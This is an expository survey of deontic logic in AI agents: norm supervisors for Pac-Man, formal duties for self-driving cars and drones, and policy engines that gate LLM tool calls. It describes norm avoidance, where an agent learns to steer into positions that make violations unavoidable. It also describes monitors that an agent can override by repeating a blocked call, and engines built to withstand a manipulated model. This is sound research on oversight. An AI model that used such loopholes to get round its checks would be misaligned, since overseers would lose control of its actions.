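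Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts are scared for a while and it can eat them for 200 points each. Pac-Man can move North, South, East or West, or Stop, but it has no separate action for eating. It eats a scared ghost by ending up in the same cell, which depends partly on where the ghost goes. An ordinary pellet earns 10 points, and each step loses 1 point. Winning adds 500 points and losing subtracts 500. The highest possible score is 2170, or 1370 for a "vegan" Pac-Man that eats no ghosts.

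In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, so a Pac-Man agent trained on the game's score can learn to hunt scared ghosts for points.

### How the supervisor works

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, left a trained policy unchanged and put a second program, the normative supervisor, in front of it. The supervisor uses a theorem prover called SPINdle and defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception or a stronger rule can override a rule. At every step of the game, the supervisor does the following:

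1. It turns the position into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2,3)", "a ghost is at (2,5)" and "the ghost is scared".
2. It adds the norm that eating the ghost is forbidden.
3. It works out which moves bring the ghost within reach. Moving north would take Pac-Man to (2,4). The ghost is one cell from there, so it is "in north range".
4. It applies a *counts-as* norm, which links a concrete action to a more abstract one. Moving north counts as eating the ghost if the ghost is scared and in north range.
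5. The prover derives that moving north is forbidden, and the supervisor deletes North from the list of moves.
6. The policy picks the move with the highest estimate from those that remain.

Step 4 largely determines what the rule means. In the terms Shi used for the two factories, the words "must not eat ghosts" could mean that Pac-Man must ensure the ghost's survival or only that it must leave survival possible. Neufeld and colleagues chose the first, cautious reading, on which any move that could end in eating counts as eating. The ghost at (2,5) may step into (2,4) or walk away, so a Pac-Man that goes north breaks the rule even if it misses the ghost.

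When every move counts as eating, the supervisor tests each move by assuming that Pac-Man ought to make it. It counts the norms that apply under this assumption, subtracts the number that the assumption defeats, and passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy. Because the score counts norms rather than measuring harm, a designer who splits one prohibition into two doubles its weight.

### What happened in the games

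The 2021 tests used batches of 100 games. Under the vegan rule, a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts ate none and won 92 games. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, with more training and 1,000 games for each set of rules. These are the results for the ghost-hunting policy.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
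|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, and avoid whole regions around them | 0% | −175.0 | 0 / 0 |

The vegan rule lowered the score by about 400 points a game, mostly points for eating ghosts, and hardly affected the number of wins. Checking a position took about a millisecond on average. Noothigattu's earlier Pac-Man, which learned vegan behavior in training, ate an average of 0.03 ghosts a game over 100 games.

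Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in the vegan games. The supervisor's logs showed that this nearly always happened in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost at each end. Neufeld and colleagues proved that, if each ghost blocks one way out, these positions and dead ends are the only ones where Pac-Man has no compliant move. Stopping doesn't help, because a ghost may walk into Pac-Man, and under the counts-as norm for Stop this is eating the ghost. Without that norm, it would be debatable whether a Pac-Man that stands still has *done* anything to the ghost.

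The opposite mismatch occurred in the vegetarian tests. Pac-Man and the blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell in the same step, and the game made the ghost scared in time for Pac-Man to eat it. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no counts-as norm applied and no rule was broken. The link therefore counts some moves as eating although the ghost survives, and misses a move that ends with the ghost eaten.

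Neufeld and colleagues dealt with this by adding a rule against "entering danger", with its own counts-as norms for particular cells. In a batch of 100 vegetarian games with this rule, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts and won 87. They applied the same idea to the vegan game by forbidding the power pellets, which led to the collapse shown in the fourth row of the table. Pac-Man can win without those pellets, but it had learned to head for them. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best move was sometimes Stop, and Pac-Man could stay still until a ghost caught it.

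### An action word needs a factual use

Neufeld and colleagues always apply deontic operators to actions and never to states. They adopt this restriction as a convention, since the logic has only one kind of letter and would allow O in front of "the ghost is scared". If action letters always come with an operator, the theory also has no plain sentence for "Pac-Man moves north", just as von Wright's 1951 system had no plain sentences about actions.

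Like DCEC, defeasible deontic logic lacks SDL's inheritance rule, so the programmers have to supply each harmless inference themselves. The prover cannot derive a ban on moving north from the ban on eating the ghost and the ordinary conditional "if Pac-Man moves north, it eats the ghost". The programmers therefore wrote the counts-as norm as "if the ghost is scared and in north range, *and eating it is forbidden*, then moving north is forbidden", with a similar rule for every other move.

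That version works only for prohibitions. Neufeld and colleagues also tried a contrary-to-duty rule with the structure of the gentle murder puzzle: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The condition of this rule mentions eating as a fact, so they needed a second set of links, running from "Pac-Man ought to move north" to eating. They tested the rule on a recorded position with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest, where every available move counted as eating. With the new rule the supervisor recommended only Stop, because going east or west would have broken both rules. (As printed, the new links yield an *obligation* to eat, whereas the standing-still rule needs the *fact* of eating, so the program presumably connects them in some other way.)

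Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, concluded that these workarounds severely limited the norms the supervisor could handle. The repair was to add a statement of the agent's action to the facts, and to define a violation as an obligation without a matching fact. In the test game for this version, a traveling merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and must negotiate if bandits attack there. Unloading the goods counts as negotiating. A merchant who enters a dangerous area commits one violation, and commits a second by fighting the bandits instead of unloading.

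The repaired version also no longer restricts obligations to actions. The merchant's first duty forbids being in a dangerous area, which is a state rather than a move. The old test only checked whether the chosen move was forbidden, so it would have needed an extra rule to detect a breach of this duty.

### Training on compliance

Pac-Man cannot learn to stay out of traps from a supervisor that only deletes moves. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore also uses the supervisor during training. Whenever Pac-Man made a move that the prover showed to be forbidden, it received a penalty of −1, recorded separately from the game score. Pac-Man learned separate estimates for the score and the penalties. Neufeld combined them in two ways, by a weighted sum and by giving strict priority to avoiding penalties. The size of the penalty does not affect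 which policies count as most compliant, because changing it multiplies every policy's expected total penalty by the same factor.

The first test used a 5-by-3 grid with a single ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. Both ways of combining the estimates led to the same policy.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
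| Score only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Score and compliance | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Score and compliance | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made Pac-Man play much worse. Training alone improved the win rate, but Pac-Man still ate one ghost in every seven games. Combining the two gave the best results on everything except violations, because Pac-Man still ate one ghost through the power-pellet accident.

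The norm in this experiment was that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent. Like McNamara's example of the man who ought to be a cooperative person, it requires something that is not an action. Three further norms connected it to the game: eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating it. With these additions, the benevolence norm produced the same prohibition as the vegan rule, "Pac-Man ought not to eat ghosts". A strict version of the restriction would reject the benevolence norm and accept the vegan rule, although both need counts-as norms before they can affect a move.

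In the full-sized maze, the strict-priority Pac-Man never left its starting position, where it could not violate any rule. The weighted version played well and, without supervision, ate an average of 0.019 blue and 0.015 orange ghosts a game. Neufeld then gave it explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, but nothing changed. The policy's inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colors, so it could not learn a rule about blue ones. With a separate input for each color, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones a game. The terms in a rule therefore need to be linked to what the agent can detect as well as to what it can do.

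### The answer-set version

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, in which a programmer writes conditions and a solver finds the combinations of facts that meet them. Some conditions can be soft, meaning that breaking them adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty. Hatschka and colleagues wrote norms as soft conditions, with more important norms at higher levels.

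Over 1,000 vegan games, Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts under the new supervisor, compared with 43 under the earlier one, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. The difference in ghosts is small enough to be due to chance. The paper also reports an advantage in the vegetarian game, with 0.001 blue ghosts eaten per game against 0.01. But the 0.01 comes from a single ghost in the 2021 batch of 100 games, and the 2022 run of 1,000 games had none.

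They also tried a harder set of norms, which they call "weak vegan":

- Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost.
- It must not eat the orange ghost, unless it has already eaten a ghost.
- After eating a ghost, it must stop for one move.

The first norm outranks the other two. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts and won 89.9% of the time. The agent took no longer to run.

The published encoding lists eating the blue ghost and eating the orange ghost among Pac-Man's actions. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that they included these for readability, and that the program they ran replaces them with bans on moving toward scared ghosts. This shortcut is reasonable in a game with five moves, but anyone checking the program against the rule has to work out what "eat" was supposed to mean from a list of coordinates and distances. Hatschka and colleagues would like to add software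 that determines which actions fulfill a given obligation. They also point to duties for which those actions would be hard to list, such as seeing to it that a child stays dry, which may require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming as well as not splashing the child.

### Who supplies the link

Under the restriction, "eat the ghost" is an acceptable complement because eating is an action. The restriction does not determine which moves count as eating, and most of the design work in these experiments went into that question. In the 2022 vegan games, the theory for a single position rarely had more than 50 rules, and only two of them, one for each ghost, stated the prohibition.

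Later methods change how an agent learns from norms. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalizes violations with a method that also handles exceptions and duties over time. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses stit formulas instead of action names.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that norm-guided learning relies on experts to write all the norms in advance, including the counts-as norms. Alcaraz's alternative, π-NoCCHIO, trains an agent under advisors that represent different parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. The advisors argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Another algorithm, ARIA, extracts the exceptions to a norm from records of behavior. This saves the experts some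 work, but ARIA has to start from a known norm. It might discover when eating a ghost is excusable, but someone would still have to specify what counts as eating a ghost.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which a learning agent gets around its norms, for instance by bringing about the exception that switches a norm off. There were already signs of this in one of the 2022 experiments, where Neufeld and colleagues let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely for the rest of a game once it had broken the vegan rule. In 1,000 games it broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Their explanation is that the points from the permitted ghosts trained the policy to get into positions where the first violation was unavoidable. The supervisor did not block the moves leading to these positions, because none of them counted as eating.

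If the agent is judged on results instead of moves, the designer doesn't have to write the link between them by hand. In AJAR, an earlier framework on which π-NoCCHIO builds, the judges assess the state that follows each action. A Pac-Man agent trained this way could be penalized whenever it ate a ghost, and could learn which moves tend to lead to that. The designer would only have to detect that a ghost had been eaten. But the agent would have to eat ghosts to learn this. That is acceptable in a game, but it would not be acceptable for a robot to hit people while learning not to.

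## Self-driving cars and the duty to bring about safe outcomes

The effect of braking or changing lanes depends on the road and on other drivers, so nobody can list in advance the moves that count as causing a crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, therefore describe the outcome instead. They put a stit ("sees to it that") operator between the obligation and a formula about the future, which makes the duty the car's even though the formula mentions no maneuver. A program can then check a model of the car against this duty before the car drives.

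### Rules for careful driving

Their main example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to demonstrating safety by counting miles driven. They put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at one in a million per hour. To show by test driving that a machine is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

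No rule can keep a car out of every accident, since a car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Under RSS, the legal duty of care therefore means never *causing* an accident and allowing for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list six rules and set two aside as too vague, one about limited visibility and one about avoiding accidents where possible. The other four are:

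- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- A car that wants to change lanes does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

### From English to a formula

Take the first rule, and let c stand for "the car hits the one ahead". The direct translation is

⊙[car: ¬c]

where ⊙ is Horty's dominance ought. The car has this duty if each of its optimal choices guarantees that there is no such collision. It can comply by braking, changing lanes or keeping its distance.

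The duty lapses when a collision is certain, since no choice can then guarantee ¬c. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, had treated it as remaining in force, and so preferred a second formula:

⊙[car: ¬[car dstit: c]]

Here dstit is the deliberative version of stit, which requires that things could have turned out otherwise. The car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about a collision. A car sliding toward an unavoidable crash complies automatically, because it has no alternative.

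The choice between the formulas matters more in ordinary traffic. The first requires the car to guarantee safety, but no choice it makes now can do that over a long stretch of road, so under this formula the car has no duty. The second requires only that no optimal choice make an avoidable collision certain. Following a meter behind another car at highway speed does not make a collision certain, so it meets this requirement. Shi found the same gap between ensuring a result and merely allowing it in the example of the two factories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect a faster, lower-level controller to keep the car safe from moment to moment, so the formula leaves out much of what makes the car safe.

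The rule about cutting in becomes a duty to see to it that every cut-in is non-reckless, which is equivalent to "there is never a reckless cut-in". The formula represents "reckless cut-in" by a single letter, so a human reader has to supply whose cut-in it is and how close is too close. RSS calculates the safe distances with equations of motion, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out so that their conclusions do not depend on them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the cars' motion in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, without any deontic operator, and proves that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel. This proof assumes that cars follow the rule, whereas the deontic check tests whether a particular controller's values favor following it.

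### What the checker computes

The checker takes a finite diagram of the car's possible states. Actions lead from one state to another, sometimes with several possible results, and each step has a numerical weight. The value of a run through the diagram depends on these weights, for example as a sum in which later steps count for less. To find out whether the car has a duty in a given state, the program does the following:

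1. For each available action, it builds a copy of the diagram in which that action comes first.
2. It finds the highest and lowest value of any run in each copy.
3. It discards an action if another action's lowest value is above its highest. The remaining actions are optimal.
4. It uses an existing program, nuXmv, to test whether every run that begins with an optimal action satisfies the formula, here "no collision".
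5. If every optimal action passes, the car has the duty.

Suppose that braking leads to runs worth between 6 and 9, and continuing leads to runs worth between 2 and 5. Only braking is optimal, so if no run after braking contains a collision, the car ought to see to it that there is no collision. If the best run after continuing is instead worth 7, the ranges overlap and both actions are optimal. In that case, if continuing can end in a collision, the car no longer has this duty, even though the road and the brakes haven't changed.

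Step 3 is cruder than Horty's definition when there are other drivers. It treats their choices as chance events, while Horty's definition compares the car's actions with those choices held fixed. Step 3 therefore counts at least as many actions as optimal, so it can omit duties that follow from Horty's definition but can't add any.

A positive answer means that the car has the duty, not that it fulfills it.

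### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller for entering and leaving a highway. If all cars use this controller, they never collide. The model allows for cars that don't use it, so *collision* is reachable from almost every state. The controller passed three mission checks: it can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and it has at least one future without a collision.

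The duty never to collide failed in every state except the one where the car has given up entering. The duty not to collide in the next step failed in the same states, as did a duty that seems almost trivial, to see to it that there is never a collision, given that there never is one. In each case another car might drive into this one, so no action by this car guarantees the result. A reader who didn't know the definition would conclude from the output that the car is free to crash.

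They then added a second driver who can help avoid collisions, and gave the car a choice between yielding and not yielding. Yielding was the only optimal action under one set of weights, while not yielding was optimal under another.

| At the point of conflict | Original controller | Weights favor yielding | Weights favor not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to see to it that it does not collide next | No | Yes | No |
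| It may refrain from waiting for the right of way | Yes | No | Yes |
| It may deliberately not wait | No | No | Yes |

The first "yes" in the second row is misleading. The original controller cannot help waiting, so it never *deliberately* waits, and it therefore counts as refraining from waiting even though it always waits. Permission is also weaker than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's explanation suggests. They explain it as being able to ensure an outcome without violating an obligation, but their definition requires only that some optimal action leave that outcome possible.

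The last two columns describe the same car with the same options. The weights also affected a permission to leave the highway within a few steps, which was meant for ambulances. The original controller had this permission, but it disappeared when the weights favored cruising considerately, even though an ambulance might need it.

### Gaps in the driving rules

The rule about right of way was the hardest to formalize. In the first attempt, each car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or all the others have given way. If a car cannot help sliding through the junction on a wet road, a theorem of the logic then implies that it ought to see to it that all the others give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this because the car does not control the others. In their replacement, the car never proceeds unless it has the right of way.

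But this is still a choice between not proceeding and having the right of way, so the same theorem applies, and the sliding car ought to see to it that it has the right of way. A sliding car that cannot make others give way no longer has the original duty, so neither result is as bad as it looks.

The English rule also doesn't require any car to ever go. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty on the cars as a group to give one of them the right of way. They leave open what this duty requires of each car.

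A more serious gap is that RSS makes a car responsible only for potential accidents that involve itself. A driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake, and a third car to run into that one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from such an accident. In deliberative stit, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so RSS allows the car to bring about the accident.

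They are right that the rule needs work, but the formula does not describe their example, because repeated braking does not guarantee how two other drivers will act. It makes an accident more likely, which this logic cannot express.

The 2020 paper treats the rule about gaps as an obligation to refrain from waiting for a perfect gap, while the 2021 paper treats it as a permission. A car that chooses to wait therefore breaks the rule only in the 2020 version. The English wording leaves open which is meant, so translating the rule into logic required choosing one.

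### Duties about probabilities

Like the robot with the unreliable latch, a car can often guarantee a probability when it cannot guarantee an outcome. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced a logic for such duties, called expected act utilitarianism. The formula ⊗[car: P≥0.99(no collision)] means that the car ought to see to it that the chance of avoiding a collision is at least 99 percent. In this logic, the optimal actions are those with the highest expected value. Despite its name, the logic does not assume utilitarian ethics, since the values can be any numbers.

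The agent's world is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It specifies the states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for arriving there. An action's value is the expected reward that follows if the agent keeps choosing as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. These are the values that reinforcement learning estimates, so a perfectly trained agent takes exactly the actions that the logic calls optimal. (The printed formula for "ought implies can" lacks a sign for possibility, so it would mean that agents always do what they ought.)

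This operator takes only the next action as given. A learning agent follows a whole policy, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "strategic" ought that covers the policy. To check a strategic obligation, their program finds the policy with the highest expected reward, deletes every action outside that policy, and tests whether the remaining model satisfies the formula. They tried it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds for the seven formulas they report.

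Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give the example of a delivery drone in high wind. Each move succeeds 70 percent of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. The shortest route passes over a playground, and the drone carries hazardous material, so the designers want it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. They adjusted the policy in small steps, using two methods. One moves toward a compromise between reward and compliance. The other alternates, improving compliance while the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75 and improving reward otherwise.

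| Policy | Expected reward | Chance of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 142 | Near 0 |
| Compromise | Just under 110 | Near 1 |
| Alternating | Almost 120 | About 0.75 |

They also tested a filter that blocks forbidden moves, much like the Pac-Man supervisor, in 24 random grid worlds where the agent had to keep its probability of avoiding coins above 0.75. An agent trained only on rewards while the filter was in place had, on average, less than a 20 percent chance of complying once it was removed.

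### Improving a policy under a constraint

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alena Makarova and Abbas build the constraint into a standard learning method, policy improvement. The constraint sets a minimum probability of success, such as reaching a goal without entering a hazard. The method starts from a policy that satisfies it and goes through the states one by one:

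1. It computes the expected reward and the probability of success under the current policy.
2. For each action in the state, it computes the probability of success if the agent takes that action and then returns to the current policy.
3. It keeps the actions whose probability meets the minimum.
4. It switches to the action with the highest expected reward among these, if that is an improvement.

The algorithm stops when a full pass leaves the policy unchanged. Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the constraint and is a local optimum, meaning that no change to the policy in a single state would raise the reward without breaking the constraint. A policy that differs in several states may still be better. They compare the results with the best policy, which they find by trying every policy.

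| Model | Required probability | Reward found | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states, reach a target | 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| 4 states, reach a target and avoid another state first | 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| 6 states, reach a target | 0.3 | 26.03 | 78.71 |
| 6 states, reach a goal and avoid a hazard first | 0.85 | A local optimum | 168.42 |

Choosing a random permitted action some of the time helps the method escape local optima. In the last test, the best setting used random choices 40 percent of the time, and 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Each test took under 0.2 seconds, but a car would need far more than six states, and the method has to revisit every state before it can stop.

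The proof also has a gap. Step 3 compares the probability of reaching the goal from each state with the minimum, but the constraint applies to the probability from the starting state. Suppose the minimum is 0.5, and the agent has a 0.6 chance of getting from the starting state to a junction and otherwise gets stuck. At the junction, one action always reaches the goal, and another reaches it half the time but earns more. The second action passes the filter because 0.5 meets the minimum, so the agent switches to it. The agent's chance of reaching the goal from the starting state then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Checking the probability from the starting state before each switch would prevent this.

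### What the designer rewarded

Under the strategic ought, the drone ought to see to whatever its highest-reward policy guarantees. That policy almost never avoids the playground, so the drone ought to see to it that it probably flies over the playground. Rerouting the drone does not change this obligation, because the rewards stay the same. The rerouted drone does what its designers wanted but violates an obligation that the logic derives from their reward function.

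An agent that always takes optimal actions cannot break a duty of this kind. If a designer rewards a car for not yielding, the checker will report that the car has no duty to avoid collisions, not that it violates one. A regulator needs the duty to stay in force so that the car can breach it.

Deriving duties from values has advantages. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane, because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it overtakes anyway, it ought to get back within two steps. This second duty is contrary-to-duty, meaning that it applies when the first is violated, and it follows from the values without anyone writing it separately. But if staying in the lane also keeps the motor's energy use within some limit, the car ought to see to that too, even if nobody cares about the limit.

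An agent can also lose a duty by failing to act on it. Suppose a car ought to let an ambulance pass now or at the next moment, and does not do so now. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the car then has the duty one would expect, to let the ambulance pass at the next moment, if its first choice was optimal. If the first choice was not optimal, the duty carries over only if the values at the next moment happen to favor it.

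Makarova and Abbas avoid some of these problems by distinguishing two value functions. One represents the agent's mission. The other would make the required behavior optimal, but nobody writes it down. Writing it down would require deciding which futures are best, and the natural way to decide is to consult the rule. They recognize that this is circular and undermines the idea that obligations come from values. Their algorithm uses only the formula inside the obligation, so the computation involves neither ⊗ nor the stit operator.

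Obligations derived from rewards are more useful for auditing an agent than for instructing it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who confirms that a nurse robot ought to help its patient, then discovers that it also ought to speed away afterwards at least 40 percent of the time. Designers have to search for such surprises, because even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 obligations, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's search tool learns from a designer's ratings which obligations are interesting. In a pilot with four graduate students and a simple grid world, the tool's suggestions scored an average of 66 out of 100, compared with 13 for random obligations. The designer still has to decide whether speeding away is a fault, because the reward function can't settle that question.

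## Policy engines for language-model agents

A language model only produces text, so it acts as an agent by writing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as install(editor, host-7), that a separate program runs. A company that deploys such an agent usually can't inspect the rewards used to train it, so it can't derive the agent's duties from them as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do for cars. Instead, the company uses written policies, and a program called a policy engine checks each tool call against them.

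### Checking a call before it runs

A tool call has the parts that an action-based rule needs. The system can identify the agent that made the call, the tool's name gives the action, and the arguments specify what the action applies to. The request comes before the action, so the engine can refuse it. "Do not install software on unmanaged hosts" therefore needs less interpretation than the ban on eating ghosts did in Pac-Man, where no move was called eating. It still needs some, because an agent with a general tool for running commands can install software without calling *install*, and the engine would have to recognize the installation from the text of the command.

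Some rules depend on earlier calls. Agent-C, a system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rejects an otherwise acceptable call if the agent has not first made a required call to the authentication tool. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides policies into four classes, shown here with office examples.

| What the rule depends on | Example |
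|---|---|
| The current call | Never delete a user's record |
| Data from earlier calls | Pay only accounts that the user has supplied |
| How recently something happened | Log in within ten minutes before paying |
| The meaning of free text | Never send an insulting message |

Monitors that check only the structure of calls can't handle the last class. Sending an insulting message and deleting a record are both actions, so restricting rules to actions does not make them checkable.

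An engine can also warn an agent and let it override the warning. The program in *AgentLTL* (2026) adds each proposed call to the record of earlier ones and tests the result against its constraints. Depending on how serious a violation is, it can stop the run, block the call and give the agent the reason, or block the call with a warning. If the agent immediately repeats the same call after a warning, the program treats this as a deliberate override and lets the call through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that short tests on a call's arguments and the state of the database can raise task success, because they stop errors that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to complete.

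### Installing software under AgenticRei

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an engine called AgenticRei. It uses an older policy language, Rei, which has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (waivers of obligations). The engine runs outside the language model, so an attacker who manipulates the model can make it attempt a forbidden call but can't make the call run. For each call, the system does the following:

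1. It reduces the call to an agent, an action and a resource.
2. It looks for matching rules and returns one of three verdicts: permitted, prohibited, or denied by default because no rule permits the call. Any internal error also leads to denial.
3. If the verdict is "permitted", it runs the call and adds the text of any attached duty to the result that the agent receives. Otherwise it returns a message about the violation.

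One example policy lets agents install software, provided that they notify the chief information security officer (CISO). The policy is a permission with an obligation attached.

| Field | Permission | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any agent | Any agent |
| Action | Install software | Notify |
| Condition | The host is a managed one | None |
| Owed to | Not used | The CISO |
| Attached duty | The obligation to notify | Not used |

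Suppose an agent calls install(editor, host-7), and host 7 is managed. The engine permits the call, the editor is installed, and the result includes a reminder to notify the CISO. A separate component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

The format follows the restriction closely. The policy declares everything in the action field to be an action, and facts about the host appear only as conditions, much as Castañeda kept circumstances apart from practitions. The format therefore cannot express "The software on host 7 ought to be up to date." Since each rule has a single actor field, the agent that has a duty is also the one that must act. The format also has an "owed to" field, which none of the logics in the earlier sections has.

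The fields leave out part of the duty, however. The printed rule contains no deadline, and only a comment for human readers specifies that the notice must be about the installation. An agent that notified the CISO of a broken printer would have performed an action of the right type. Joshi and colleagues also say the installation is permitted only if the agent accepts the duty, but none of the steps they describe depends on the agent's acceptance.

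AgenticRei distinguishes "forbidden" from "not permitted" in its verdicts, as von Wright did in his later work. It blocks a call that no rule mentions, but logs the reason as a gap in the policy rather than a prohibition.

### Conflicts and waivers

Another example policy forbids every agent to export regulated data, but permits agents with a credential from the compliance office to export it. Both rules apply to an agent with the credential. In SDL they would contradict each other, because "permitted" means "not forbidden". AgenticRei keeps both rules and adds a third that gives the permission priority over the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues prefer this to settling conflicts by the order of the rules in a file, because an auditor can see who gave which rule priority.

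Waivers work in the same way. A payments agent may make high-value payments only with the treasury's approval. It must then file a report with the US financial-crimes authority, unless the other party is legally exempt from reporting. In von Wright's 1951 system, a waiver would be a permission not to file the report, which contradicts the obligation to file it. In the agent's policy, the obligation remains, and a priority rule lets the waiver override it.

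The printed payments policy has two faults. The engine denies whatever no rule permits, and the policy's only permission requires treasury approval, so the agent can't make even a small payment without approval unless another policy allows it. The policy also attaches the duty to report to every approved payment, although Joshi and colleagues say it applies only above a reporting threshold. Restricting obligations to actions would not have caught either mistake, because every action field in the policy already contains an action.

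The evaluation of AgenticRei is small. On a single machine, the prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, including less than one millisecond to look up the rules, which is fast enough to check every call. Joshi and colleagues report no tests of whether agents fulfilled their duties or how often the first step identified the wrong action. The prototype checks a credential by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a signature, and work on connecting it to commercial agent software was still under way.

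### Enforcing a duty to act

Refusing calls can enforce a prohibition, provided that the agent has no other way of doing the same thing, but it can't make an agent notify anyone. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) observes that such a gate "can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one", so the remaining failures are omissions. AgenticRei guarantees that the duty to notify is recorded, but whether the agent fulfills it depends on how the language model responds to a line of text at the end of a tool's output, and the alert comes only after the deadline.

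One remedy is to make the duty a condition of an operation the agent is attempting. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes ARGUS, a system that works out which security obligations apply to an operation and checks them before the operation can take effect. The obligations come from the host's own rules, so the agent can't escape them by changing its plan or switching tools. Before an agent modifies a file, for example, ARGUS checks that a separate, identical copy of the original exists. It doesn't just check that the agent called a backup tool, because the tool may have failed. The obligation is therefore about a state, and an identical copy from last night's automatic backup would satisfy it. An action-based obligation, such as "call the backup tool first", would be easier to check but would protect the file less well.

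The same method could block an installation until the CISO had been notified, but the notice would then report an installation that had not happened yet and might never happen. The method also cannot enforce an obligation on an agent with nothing left to do. If a payments agent has made its last payment of the day, the engine has no further call to block until the agent files the report.

Another remedy is to check the agent's plan for missing actions. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for an in-car assistant. Suppose the policy requires the windows to be closed whenever the air conditioning is on, and the assistant plans only to switch on the air conditioning. Before the plan runs, a program estimates the car's resulting state, finds that the windows will still be open, and lists closing them as a missing action. If it can't predict a tool call's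 effect, it marks that part of the state as unknown. This check catches omissions before they cause harm, but someone has to specify how each tool changes the car's state.

The simplest way to handle a routine duty is for the engine to perform it, so the program that permits the installation could also send the notice. As with McNamara's manager and assistant, it is debatable whether the agent would then have fulfilled its duty, but the CISO would still receive the notice. This approach would not work for a duty to explain *why* the software was needed, because the agent may be the only one with that information.

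Joshi and colleagues instead plan to improve the evidence by having the CISO's system issue a signed receipt for each notice, which the engine would store with the duty. The receipt would show that the notice arrived, which is more than the rule requires. If the mail server loses the message, the engine has no proof that the agent performed the action *notify*, even though it did.

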